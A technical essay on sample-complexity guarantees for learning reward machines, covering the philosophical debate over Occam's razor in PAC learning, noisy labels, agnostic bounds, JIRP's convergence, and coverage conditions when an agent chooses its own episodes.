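Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) proves a theorem about a learner that searches only the most complex hypotheses, and as many of them as an Occam algorithm would search among the simplest. The sample bound is the same because the number of hypotheses is the same. Herrmann argues that if the original theorem justified a preference for simple hypotheses, the new one would justify a preference for complex ones. For automata, one could set a maximum of 1,000 states and search only 2^44 of the automata with exactly that many.

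Both theorems are valid, so something else must explain why learning succeeds. Herrmann attributes the success to an unstated assumption that the hypothesis space has a "similarity property". This means that any part of the space the learner might search contains a hypothesis close enough to the target to fit the sample.

Ming Li, a co-author of *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, doubted that the example was really about complex hypotheses. Li replied in a mailing-list thread opened by Leuenberger (2024), *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, that if an argument favours only a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because there are so few of them.

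This is right when a short program can generate the list. Shalizi's rules have such a program, and "done at the 730th mail" fully describes an automaton with 731 states. It is wrong for the random tables, because a 44-bit number identifies one of them only to someone who already has the list, and a random list almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. If complexity were measured relative to the list, an automaton would count as simple just for being on it.

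### Keeping the target within reach

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, accept Herrmann's conclusion that the theorem gives no reason to believe simple hypotheses, but reject the reasoning behind it. One of their objections is that a "most complex" hypothesis need not exist. One can always add unreachable states to an automaton, so there is no largest transition table for a given behaviour. Shalizi considers this objection unfair, since Herrmann's construction is well defined once a notation is fixed, and Occam algorithms depend on notation too. The objection is also weak for automata, because a limit on the number of states makes the class finite, and a fast algorithm can remove any automaton's superfluous states. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that this flaw is not fatal to Herrmann's general argument.

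Their better objection concerns the fourth premise. An Occam algorithm's size limit is never below the size of the target, so its list always includes the target, and some hypothesis on the list always fits, without any need for a similarity property. A learner that starts from the complex end has no such guarantee unless it extends its list all the way down to the target.

In the delivery task, with a ceiling of 1,000 states, a list that starts with the largest automata and reaches down to a four-state target contains nearly all of the 2^50,829 tables, and the formula gives a bound of about 705,000 episodes. If the list starts with the smallest automata, the bound is 703. The difference arises because there are far fewer small automata than large ones. A designer can order the list so that the bound is low for every small target, but no order makes it low for every large target.

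Herrmann and the two critics are partly talking about different learners. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out, the size limit in Herrmann's definition depends on the length and number of the examples but not on the size of the target. If a designer fixes four states and the task needs five, the list may contain no automaton that fits, so success requires a further assumption, as Herrmann says. A learner that keeps adding states until something fits will always find an automaton. Keinath-Esmail and Louis are right that it needs no similarity assumption, but the number of episodes it needs depends on the unknown size of the target.

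Herrmann also complained that the theorem proves the less interesting direction, that Occam algorithms imply learnability. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply by citing Board and Pitt's converse, which Keinath-Esmail had repaired, though they do not think it supports the razor. The converse leaves open whether another learner would do better than an Occam algorithm. They consider simplicity a convenient way to arrange hypotheses because size has a lowest value from which a search can start, but in principle any other discrete measure with a lowest value could serve. They read the grander passages of the 1987 paper as "decorative prose" that specialists know not to take literally.

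### Simplicity as a property of the class

Sterkenburg (2023) tries to defend a version of the razor in which simplicity is a property of the class, not of the individual automaton. A class is simple if its VC dimension is low, which does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, and a lower one gives a stronger guarantee. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to choose the simplest class that their knowledge of the task allows. Without that last condition, they would choose a class with a single automaton, which leaves nothing to learn.

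By this measure, the 2^44 random automata form a simple class, because their VC dimension is at most 44, compared with at most 41 for the four-state class. Sterkenburg accepts such cases and says that a small class of complicated hypotheses still has low capacity. The argument therefore justifies preferring a class with few hypotheses, and a designer who wants small automata needs another reason.

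The 2026 sequel considers a designer who cannot commit to one small class. The designer orders many classes and picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class. If the automaton must fit every trace and the classes are ordered by number of states, the designer picks a minimal consistent automaton.

Sterkenburg's main argument for this rule is that it helps a lot when the designer is lucky and does little harm otherwise. For example, a designer might be prepared to consider automata with up to 16 states. Without an ordering, the same requirement applies to every consistent automaton in the class. With an ordering, the designer divides δ equally among the 16 sizes.

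| States in the learned automaton | Episodes without an ordering | Episodes with an ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,751 | 758 |
| 8 | 4,751 | 1,923 |
| 16 | 4,751 | 4,806 |

The ordering saves almost 4,000 episodes if four states turn out to be enough, and costs 55 if the task needs all sixteen.

One objection is that this is circular. The philosopher John Norton holds that an ordering helps only if it matches facts about the domain, so a preference for simplicity is a disguised claim about the world. Sterkenburg replies that the rule is a strategy, which can be sensible even when nobody knows whether the world is simple. The designer can also tell from the error bound when the strategy has worked badly. If the smallest automaton that fits 703 traces has 16 states, the bound is about 0.35, and the designer can collect more data or reconsider the class.

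This reply justifies having an ordering, but not any particular one. A designer could put the 2^44 random automata before the small ones and need similarly few extra examples, though that choice would help on almost no task. Sterkenburg concedes that the theory doesn't determine which ordering is best, and claims only that using one is more than a convenience, because it helps us predict accurately. Keinath-Esmail and Louis would call the same practice pragmatic. They agree with Sterkenburg about what the mathematics proves, but disagree about what to call the preference.

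Herrmann, the former critic, has since adopted this position. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write that theorems connect the simplicity of a class with good generalisation, but that no such theorem exists for the simplicity of an individual model. Their subject is deep learning, where researchers often explain good predictions by saying that training favours simple models among those that fit the data perfectly. They argue that this explanation appeals to simplicity where a proof is missing.

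Evidence that an automaton with few states will suffice has to come from the tasks. Keinath-Esmail and Louis mention experiments in which neural networks, which have a built-in bias towards simple functions, learned simple Boolean functions well but did poorly on the vast majority, which are complex. They take the success of such networks on real data to suggest that much of the data people care about is simple, and they regard the reason for this as an open question. A more ordinary reason to expect few states in a task like the delivery is that somebody had to describe it. A person who states the task in two rules, coffee before office and no broken decorations, has described an automaton with four states.

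## Noisy rewards and tasks that no small automaton fits

A four-state automaton may describe the delivery task exactly and still contradict the agent's records. Suppose the sensor that reports "done" or "not done" after each event is wrong 10 percent of the time, at random. If all five events are equally likely, about 140 of 703 traces begin with the event "nothing", and about 14 of those show "done" right after it, while the rest show "not done". An automaton always gives the same output after the same events, so no automaton of any size, not even a lookup table, is consistent with these traces.

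An agent may instead get a single success bit at the end of each episode, showing whether it delivered the coffee. The error of an automaton is then the probability that it gets this bit wrong on a new trace. Two random traces of 20 events are almost never identical, so some automaton fits every bit even when some of the bits are wrong.

### The cost of fitting every label

The sensor's mistakes follow no rule, so an automaton that reproduces them has to store them. If the sensor flips each label with probability η, it takes about m·H(η) bits to record which of m labels it flipped, where

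H(η) = −η·log₂ η − (1−η)·log₂(1−η)

is the *binary entropy* of η. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so the mistakes in 703 episodes take about 330 bits, compared with 44 for the delivery table. More episodes don't help, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the sample. With ε = 0.05, the Occam theorem covers only hypotheses of at most 0.072 bits per episode, and a noise rate of 0.9 percent is enough to exceed this.

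Automata need even more space than the entropy suggests. About 70 of the 703 success bits are wrong, and a prefix tree of exceptions adds up to 21 states for each wrong bit. The resulting automaton may have almost 1,500 states, although the task needs only four.

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, bounded the error of a learner that returns the shortest program fitting every noisy label. They first bounded the length of this program, then the error of any learner that returns programs that short. At 10 percent noise, about 2^(0.47m) programs are short enough. A program that mismatches a fresh noisy label with probability q fits the whole sample with probability (1−q)^m. For large m, the union bound therefore rules out every q above 1 − 2^(−0.47), or 28 percent. Sensor noise causes some of these mismatches, so the program is wrong about the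 true outcome on at most 22 percent of new traces. Manoj and Srebro call this *tempered* overfitting.

### Choosing the automaton with the fewest disagreements

The learner can do better by giving up consistency and choosing the automaton in H that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that this works for independent random flips at any rate below one half. An automaton with error d disagrees with a reported label if it is wrong and the sensor is right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

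d(1−η) + (1−d)η = η + d(1−2η).

The target's rate of disagreement is η, and a bad automaton's is above η + ε(1−2η). In the delivery example these are 10 percent and 14 percent. The sample has to be large enough to keep the target's observed rate below 12 percent and every bad automaton's above it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives

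m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²),

which is about 44,700 episodes, compared with 703 without noise.

Most of this increase comes from the method of proof, since the same formula gives 28,600 episodes even for η = 0. A direct comparison between a bad automaton and the target needs far fewer. Where the two predict the same bit, a flipped label counts against both, so only the traces on which they differ matter. On those traces, the bad automaton does at least as well as the target only if the sensor flipped at least half of the labels. A Chernoff bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's for rare events, limits the probability of this to (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1−η))))^m. The union bound then gives

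m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ( ε(1 − 2√(η(1−η))) ).

For η = 0.1 the last bracket is 0.4, so 1,756 episodes are enough.

| Noise rate | Episodes, Angluin and Laird's formula | Episodes, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28,600 | 703 |
| 10% | 44,700 | 1,756 |
| 20% | 79,500 | 3,511 |
| 30% | 179,000 | 8,410 |
| 40% | 716,000 | 34,750 |

Angluin and Laird note that Laird had found a bound with 1/ε in place of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this result to any class of VC dimension d. It shows that, up to logarithmic factors, d/(εΔ²) examples are enough when the noise rate is 1/2 − Δ.

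The learner can count disagreements without knowing η, but the user needs an upper limit on η to calculate m. Angluin and Laird find one by testing a series of guesses. The user first guesses 1/4 and accepts the guess if some automaton in H disagrees with less than 1/8 of the labels. Otherwise the user tries 3/8 with a disagreement limit of 5/16, then 7/16 with a limit of 13/32, and so on, drawing a new and larger sample for each guess. If the true noise rate is 10 percent, the first guess will usually pass. Learning with an assumed limit of 25 percent noise then takes about 5,200 episodes by the direct comparison, in addition to those used for the estimate.

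These figures hold only if the flips are random. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that, for a very wide range of classes, no learner can reach error ε if an adversary can replace a share ε or more of the examples. If five percent of the episodes were malicious, the delivery learner could not reach its target error.

Noise that depends on the trace can also mislead the learner. Suppose the success sensor misses 60 percent of the deliveries in which the agent picked up mail on the way. An automaton that treats every trace with a mail pickup as a failure then fits the labels better than the target does, even if the average noise rate is well below one half.

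Finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can be much harder than finding a consistent one. Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements is NP-hard even for conjunctions of unnegated variables, although a consistent conjunction is easy to find.

The rule also fails if the number of states is unlimited, because the automaton with the fewest disagreements may be a lookup table. Sakakibara (1990), in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, therefore requires only a short hypothesis with a low enough disagreement rate. If the user knows that the noise rate is at most 10 percent, any short automaton that disagrees with at most 12 percent of the labels is acceptable. Its size may grow with the sample, as in the original Occam condition.

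### When every four-state automaton is wrong

The target may lie outside the class even with a perfect sensor. If the agent must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office, the smallest correct automaton has six states. An *agnostic* guarantee compares the learner's automaton with the best one in the class instead of with the target.

Course notes from UMass take this step with Hoeffding's inequality. If every automaton's error on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error, the automaton with the lowest sample error is within ε of the best. This requires

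m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²,

or about 28,600 episodes for the delivery class. Course notes from UBC have |H|+1 in place of 2|H|, since overestimating an automaton's error does harm only if that automaton is the best one. This lowers the figure to about 28,100.

The square appears because one mistake no longer eliminates an automaton. The learner may have to tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent. Averages over m episodes fluctuate in proportion to 1/√m, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many episodes. Random flips did not lead to the square because they affected both automata equally wherever the two agreed. When no small automaton fits the task, the two may be wrong on entirely different traces. They then differ on 45 percent of all traces, and the better one is right on only five in nine of those.

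Even with this guarantee, the learner's choice may be wrong on 17 percent of traces if the best four-state automaton is wrong on 12 percent. For the coffee-and-mail task, a larger class works better, because with correct labels a consistent six-state automaton reaches an error of 0.05 after 1,251 episodes. The agnostic bound is more useful when adding states doesn't help.

### One trace, two rewards

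Adding states to the automaton doesn't help when the task depends on something the event detectors don't report. Suppose the agent has no detector for decorations and records a broken one as nothing. The same trace, "coffee, nothing, office", then ends in "done" if the agent crossed an empty square and in "not done" if it stepped on a decoration. An automaton can at best predict the more common outcome.

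Faulty detectors can have the same effect. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses an office of two rows and five columns, where the agent must bring coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. In one example, the detector wrongly reports an obstacle on an empty square next to the office. A route across that square and a route across a real obstacle can then both produce the trace nothing, coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, although the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. If the task accepts either coffee or water, however, a detector that mistakes water for coffee leaves the rewards predictable.

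A learner that adds a state whenever the solver finds no consistent machine will never stop on contradictory traces. It can check for them first by building the prefix tree and looking for a state with two different outputs. Verginis and colleagues instead limit the machine to four states in their house experiments and fall back on the last valid machine. For each square and event, their agent keeps a probability that the event occurs there and updates it with every observation. When these beliefs change enough, the agent discards its stored traces and infers a new machine. They tested the method on 75 floor plans, where the task was to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. In a version that never updated its beliefs, inference took so long on 12 plans that they excluded those plans.

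They prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if its event labels are all correct from some episode onwards and the episodes are long enough. For an environment with S squares and a machine with n states, the proof requires episodes of at least 2^(S+1)·(n+1) − 1 steps. That is 10,239 steps for a four-state machine in their ten-square office, and about 3 × 10^33 for the same machine on the usual 108-square office grid. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and does not bound the number of episodes needed.

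### Noisy rewards in practice

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* deals with rewards that vary in size. In its mining task, the agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a fluctuating price. Each transition of a *stochastic reward machine* outputs a probability distribution instead of a fixed reward. The learner is given a limit on the noise in advance and accepts a machine if every recorded reward is within that limit of the predicted mean. If a new trace violates this condition, the learner first tries to shift the predicted means. If that fails, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples.

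The experiments compared this method with Xu and colleagues' noiseless learner and with a baseline that replays each counterexample to average out the noise. Each method had ten runs on a mining task and ten on a farming task. In the mining task, the new method reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which used 20 replays per counterexample. In the farming task, the same sequence of events rarely recurs, so the baseline stalled waiting for five repetitions. The noiseless learner timed out on both tasks, having inferred larger and larger machines in the mining task. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

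This kind of noise is easier to handle than flipped labels. If a delivery earned a reward between 0.8 and 1.2 and everything else earned 0, a learner could round each reward and the original 703 episodes would be enough. With flipped success bits, the noise limit has to be 0.5, and a one-state machine that always predicts 0.5 fits every record. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that the noise never hides the difference between two mean rewards. Under this assumption, it proves that the learner converges to an optimal policy, but it gives no finite-sample bound.

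### Noisy events in practice

In Parac and colleagues' experiments, the event detectors are noisy, but the agent knows for certain whether an episode ended in success. Even an accurate detector can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. If 2 of 108 squares have a coffee machine and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, a report of coffee is true with probability only 0.65.

Their method draws ten plausible traces from each noisy one and gives each distinct trace a penalty that rises with how often it was drawn. A solver then looks for the reward machine that minimizes the sum of its length and the penalties for the traces it fails to explain. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming that the machine is in one particular state.

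The experiments tested the method on three office tasks, using five sets of ten random maps. In the main experiments, the noise affected only the sensors for the first events the task required. A report from these sensors was true with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, the agent did about as well as one with a handcrafted machine, though it took longer to reach that level. A learner that ignored the noise did well only with perfect sensors, and a recurrent neural network never solved the tasks reliably. When the probability was 0.8, performance was high on tasks with up to three locations to visit in order, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. On the four-location task at that noise level, the solver took 27 percent of the training time on average and 75 percent in the worst case.

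The score also determines how many unexplained traces justify a longer machine. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) analyses a general rule of this kind, which weights the length of the hypothesis by λ against its mistakes. With λ = 1, the learner minimises the length of a two-part description, the hypothesis plus the corrections to its labels. A more cautious standard choice is to let λ grow roughly as √m.

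Parac and colleagues' default penalties add up to 3,200 regardless of the number of traces, so their λ in effect grows in proportion to m. If a rule adds 6 to the machine's length, the learner will leave it out whenever the traces it explains carry less than 0.19 percent of the total penalty, even after millions of episodes. Totals of 100 or 200 produced machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. Parac and colleagues also construct a case in which the learner switches between two wrong machines forever, and they do not prove a finite-sample bound.

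The agnostic bound gives a rough figure for the error under this kind of noise. Suppose the outcomes are correct, but the detector independently misreads each event with probability 0.005. About 9.5 percent of 20-event traces then contain a misreading, so the target is wrong on at most that share when it runs on the reported events. After 28,600 episodes, the four-state automaton that fits the most traces is probably wrong on at most 14.5 percent of new ones. This calculation requires a fixed policy, but the policies of all these reward-machine learners change as they alternate between inferring a machine and acting on it.

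## Episodes chosen by the agent: which guarantee survives

The sample bounds require a fixed policy. An agent that learns while it acts plans its routes with the latest machine, and those routes determine which traces it sees next. Its episodes are then neither independent nor drawn from a single distribution, and its final policy may produce traces that were rare in its data.

### Acting, comparing and refitting

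Xu and colleagues call their algorithm JIRP, for "joint inference of reward machines and policies". The agent starts with a guess at the reward machine. For each of the machine's states, it keeps a table of *q-values*, which estimate the future reward of each action on each square. It then repeats four steps.

1. The agent runs an episode. It usually takes the action with the highest q-value for the machine's current state, and occasionally a random one.
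2. After every action it updates the tables for all of the machine's states. For the current state it uses the reward it received, and for each other state the reward that the guessed machine would output there.
3. At the end of the episode it compares the rewards it received with those the machine predicts. If they agree, it does not store the trace and starts another episode.
4. If they disagree, it stores the trace as a *counterexample*. It then infers a smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples, resets the q-values and goes back to the first step.

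In the delivery task, suppose the first guess has one state and always outputs "not done". This is right for every episode without a delivery, so the agent stores nothing, even after a hundred episodes in which it walks into the office without coffee. The first delivery (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office) is a counterexample. The smallest machine that fits this one trace has two states and outputs "done" on the first visit to the office, with or without coffee. This machine is wrong on all hundred discarded episodes. The next visit without coffee is the second counterexample, and the machine grows to three states.

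The Occam bound does not apply to a sample selected in this way, because its proof requires the automaton to agree with every trace the agent drew. JIRP's machine only has to agree with the traces that contradicted earlier machines, so it may fit all of these and still be wrong about most of the episodes the agent has run.

### Convergence in the limit

Xu and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy as the number of episodes goes to infinity, but they don't give a sample bound. The first part of the proof shows that the refitting must stop. Each new machine fits all earlier counterexamples, and each earlier machine contradicts at least one of them, so the agent never picks the same machine twice. A smallest machine that fits the counterexamples never has more states than the true one, and only finitely many machines are that small. For the delivery task,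 this argument gives an upper limit of 2.93 trillion refits.

The second part shows that the last machine is right on every trace the environment can produce. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, every possible route within the time limit has a positive probability and eventually occurs. If the last machine were wrong on some possible trace, it would also be wrong on one with at most 2^(S+1)·(n+1) − 1 events, for S squares and n states, and the agent would eventually meet and store that trace. This limit is the same as in Verginis and colleagues' proof, and it exceeds 10^33 on the office grid. The exponential comes from an automaton that recognises the possible event sequences. This automaton may need a state for every subset of squares, because many squares may be compatible with the same events.

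Xu and colleagues used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps in their experiments. They also replaced the search for a smallest machine with a fast state-merging method, and they note that the guarantee fails for this method. The theorem therefore does not cover the runs they report, but the agent still did well in them. In one task, a simulated car had to follow right-of-way rules. The agent reached an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two standard methods stayed near zero reward for up to two million. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the agent needed 400,000 steps, and the standard methods reached half the optimal reward in 600,000.

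Convergence in the limit does not bound the number of episodes needed. Suppose an agent with four actions acts at random on 10 percent of its steps, so that it takes any particular unplanned action with probability 0.025. A counterexample that requires five such actions at fixed steps turns up about once in 100 million episodes.

If the agent predicted each outcome by a majority vote among all automata in H that agree with everything it has seen, it would make at most 41 wrong predictions, whatever policies it followed and in whatever order. This is because each wrong prediction would eliminate at least half of the remaining automata, there are at most 2.93 trillion different behaviours, and the target is never eliminated. But to plan with the vote, the agent would have to keep track of trillions of automata. JIRP uses a single machine, so this bound does not apply to it.

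### Keeping every trace

The agent can recover a sample bound by keeping all its traces, including those that its machine predicted correctly. To limit the solver's load, the agent can give it only the counterexamples, check the resulting machine against the full record, add any traces the machine contradicts, and repeat until the machine agrees with every trace. If a machine is the smallest that fits part of the record and it also fits the rest, then no smaller machine fits the full record.

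The proof has to allow for policies that depend on earlier episodes. Let e_t(h) be the probability, given everything that happened before episode t, that automaton h gets at least one label wrong in episode t. For one automaton h, fixed in advance, define

W_t = exp( e_1(h) + … + e_t(h) )

as long as h has agreed with every trace, and W_t = 0 from its first mistake onwards. In episode t the automaton survives with probability 1 − e_t(h), and W then grows by a factor of exp(e_t(h)). Given the past, the expected value of W_t is therefore

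(1 − e_t(h)) · exp(e_t(h)) · W_(t−1) ≤ W_(t−1),

by the same inequality, 1−x ≤ e^(−x), as in the proof for independent traces. A quantity that never rises on average, given its past, is a *supermartingale*. This one starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Ville's inequality it has probability at most δ/|H| of ever reaching |H|/δ. A union bound over H then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every automaton in H that agrees with all m traces satisfies

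e_1(h) + … + e_m(h) < ln( |H|/δ ).

For the delivery task the right-hand side is 35.1, so after 703 episodes the average error probability is below 0.05. This is the same number of episodes as for independent traces, which are the case where all the e_t(h) are equal. Ville's inequality also covers every m at once, so a user may check the bound after each episode and stop at any time. Dividing δ among the checks, as the simpler argument did, is safe but unnecessary.

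Statisticians use related bounds for data from adaptive experiments, in which earlier results influence later treatments. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) bounds a collection of martingales at once. A plain union bound over the collection would not work, so the paper uses *chaining*, which approximates a large class by a series of finite ones.

The 0.05, however, now refers to the current machine's error on a policy picked at random from the 703 that the agent has already used. This average can be low even if the machine has a large error under some of those policies. If the machine had no error under the first 653 policies and an error of 0.5 under each of the last 50, the average would be about 0.036, which the bound allows. The bound also does not cover policy 704. After fitting the machine, the agent chooses that policy by looking for the routes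 on which the machine predicts the most reward.

### From prediction to behaviour

To say something about a new policy, we need to know how far its traces differ from those in the data. Let D be the distribution of the recorded traces, or the average of the distributions if the agent changed its policy. Suppose the new policy π makes no trace more than C times likelier than D does. Adding up the probabilities of all the traces that the machine gets wrong gives

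error under π ≤ C · (error under D) ≤ Cε.

The next step is from errors to reward. Let V(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true task, and V̂(π) the return that the learned machine predicts. The two differ only on traces where the machine is wrong, and there by at most G, the range of possible returns. So for any policy within the ratio C,

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ CGε.

Now let π* be the best policy under the true task and π̂ the policy that the agent computes from its machine. The regret splits into three parts:

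V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy according to the machine. Each of the other two is at most CGε, so

regret ≤ 2CGε.

This assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows exactly how its actions move it around the grid. In the delivery task, a successful episode returns 1 and any other returns 0, so G = 1. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 · C, which is uninformative once C exceeds 10.

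Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of the same form for the reverse case, where the agent knows the rewards and learns the environment's dynamics. Their regret bound multiplies the model's error by the average of two ratios, one for the learned policy and one for the policy it is compared with. They constructed examples in which the bound holds with equality. They consider the second ratio unavoidable, since no learner can match a policy that spends its time where there is little data. The first ratio is the weakness of learning from a fixed batch, because nobody knows the learned policy in advance.

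Comparing whole traces makes C larger than necessary. If an agent explores by moving in one of four directions at random at each step, a particular ten-step route has a probability of about one in a million. Many routes produce the same trace, but the ratio for a single trace may still be huge. The derivation also works if we group the wrong traces by the event on which the outputs of the target and the learned machine first differ, together with the states of the two machines at that point. If π makes no group more than C times likelier than D does, the learned machine's error under π is still at most Cε.

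### The shortcut across a decoration

The three-state automaton with the coffee rule but no decoration rule shows how much the ratio can matter. It makes mistakes only when the agent reaches the office while the target is in *failed* and the learned machine is in *has coffee*. If only 1 exploratory episode in 1,000 contains this combination, a sample of 703 episodes misses it about half the time, and the learner may then return this automaton. Its error on exploratory episodes is 0.001, one fiftieth of the guaranteed bound.

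If the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office crosses a decoration, an agent that plans with this automaton takes that route in every episode. The automaton predicts a reward of 1, but the agent receives 0. Under the optimised policy, a mistake that occurred once in 1,000 episodes now occurs in every episode, so C = 1,000 and the bound Cε is exactly 1. A longer route around the decoration would have earned the full reward, so the regret is also 1, the largest possible value.

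An unlucky draw of traces is only part of the explanation. Ross and Bagnell describe how a model that underestimates the cost of a rarely visited region makes the learned policy more likely to go there. The planner picks the route with the best predicted outcome, so it favours routes that the machine overrates.

The data must guarantee an error of 0.05/C to keep the error of every policy with ratio C below 0.05 and its regret below 0.1. The table gives the number of episodes this requires for the delivery class, again with δ = 0.01.

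| Largest ratio C | Error the data must guarantee | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 703 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 7,021 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 70,208 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | about 702,000 |

A designer who already suspected the decorations would need only about 4,600 exploratory episodes to have a 0.99 probability of seeing at least one in which a broken decoration is followed by a delivery. The 702,000 episodes protect against every mistake that a four-state automaton could make, including mistakes nobody has thought of. Changing how the agent explores is more efficient than collecting that many episodes. If 1 exploratory episode in 10 included a broken decoration and a delivery, the ratio for this mistake would be 10 instead of 1,000.

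An agent that still receives rewards discovers the mistake in its first planned episode. Under JIRP, the trace (coffee, decoration, office) with the output "not done" becomes a counterexample. The next machine may be the three-state automaton in which a decoration only spills the coffee. The agent will then avoid decorations while it carries coffee but may still break one on the way to the coffee machine, which produces another counterexample. This process takes a few broken decorations rather than hundreds of thousands of exploratory episodes. The correction comes too late if even one broken decoration is unacceptable, and it never comes if the agent gets no feedback after training.

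Mistakes that underestimate reward are harder to correct, because the agent's plans test only the predictions of high reward. Suppose the machine wrongly implies that passing the mail square spoils the coffee. The agent will plan a route around that square in every episode, so none of its planned traces will contradict the machine. Only a random action can take it across the square while it is carrying coffee.

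### What the data have to cover

Researchers in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed record, call ratios like C *concentrability* coefficients. The strongest condition on these coefficients covers all policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as "a simple but fairly strong notion of coverage", since the data must include every reachable state. Even this condition was not known to be enough to learn a value function (a function that predicts future reward) efficiently from a class that contains the right one. The regret bound for reward machines avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can plan perfectly once it has a machine.

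*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) shows that offline learning reduces efficiently to regression, an ordinary prediction problem, when the data have all-policy coverage. All-policy coverage means that the data include everything any policy would do, up to a constant factor. The title refers to the harder case, in which an agent has to find such data itself.

A weaker condition requires the data to cover only the best policy. The data in the decoration example satisfy it, because deliveries that avoid decorations are common in the record. The agent still fails, because its own policy has the ratio of 1,000. The derivation of 2CGε therefore needs the data to cover both policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) instead changes the learner by adding a regularisation term to its objective. The method at first needs coverage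 of two policies, the best one for the regularised problem and the best one for the original. A refinement competes with the original optimum using coverage of a single policy.

Forbidding policies that depart too far from the recorded episodes is a simple way to avoid the trap in the delivery task. None of the 703 recorded episodes contains a delivery after a broken decoration, so with 99 percent confidence such episodes have a probability below 0.66 percent. A policy that produces one every time therefore has a ratio of at least 150. An agent limited to a ratio of 10 would reject the shortcut and take the longer route, but it would also reject any good route missing from its data.

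### Testing one policy

The easiest check is to fix both the machine and the policy and run 90 fresh episodes, the same test that works for an automaton of any size. If the machine labels all of them correctly, the user can accept that its error under this policy is at most 0.05. The shortcut policy would fail in the first episode.

A clean test bounds only one of the two errors in the regret derivation. It shows that the policy earns within 0.05 · G of what the machine predicts. A better policy may still exist, because the machine may predict too low a reward for the best one. The test result also stops applying once the agent changes its policy.

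JIRP performs a version of this test as it runs. After each refit, every episode either produces a counterexample or counts as clean for the current machine. The supermartingale argument applies to that machine from the moment the agent adopts it, even while the q-values and the policy keep changing. After 90 clean episodes, the machine's average error over the policies used since the refit is below 0.05, with 99 percent confidence. To cover the whole series of machines, the user can allow the j-th machine a failure probability of δ/(j(j+1)). The tenth machine then needs about 180 clean episodes for the same error bound. JIRP therefore has a finite guarantee, but it rests on the episodes that the agent did not store, and the stored sample is useless for this purpose. Like the bound for a full record, the guarantee concerns policies already used.

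### Collecting data where the policy goes

Ross and Bagnell address this by also collecting data from the learned policies. Their method, an extension of DAgger, alternates between fitting a model and gathering new data. Half of the new samples come from a fixed exploration distribution and half from the current policy, and the learner fits its next model to all the data collected so far. If the fitting method performs nearly as well over time as the best single model in hindsight, the ratio for the learned policy disappears from the regret bound. Only the ratio for the comparison policy remains, so the exploration data should ideally cover the states that good policies visit. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the series, or to one chosen from it at random, but not necessarily to the last one.

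Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using exploration data from three sources: an expert controller, the same controller with added noise, and random disturbances of the desired flight path. In the hovering task, DAgger worked with all three sources, while learning from a fixed batch worked well with only one. An older method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell conclude that exploration data must keep a fixed share of the sample, because otherwise the growing amount of data from the learned policies outweighs it. JIRP has no separate exploration distribution and relies on occasional random actions.

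Another approach is to explore systematically before any planning begins. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, describe an agent that first ignores rewards altogether. For each observation (in the delivery task, each square), it learns policies that reach that observation, and it then collects data with a random mixture of all these policies. From the data it estimates how the environment moves. With this estimate and a good planner, it can find a near-optimal policy for any reward that depends on the history. For O observations, A actions, H steps and an accuracy of ε, the leading term of the number of episodes is

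O^5 · A^3 · H^2 · G^2 / ε^2,

up to constants and logarithms. On the 108-square office grid, with four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.5 × 10^17.

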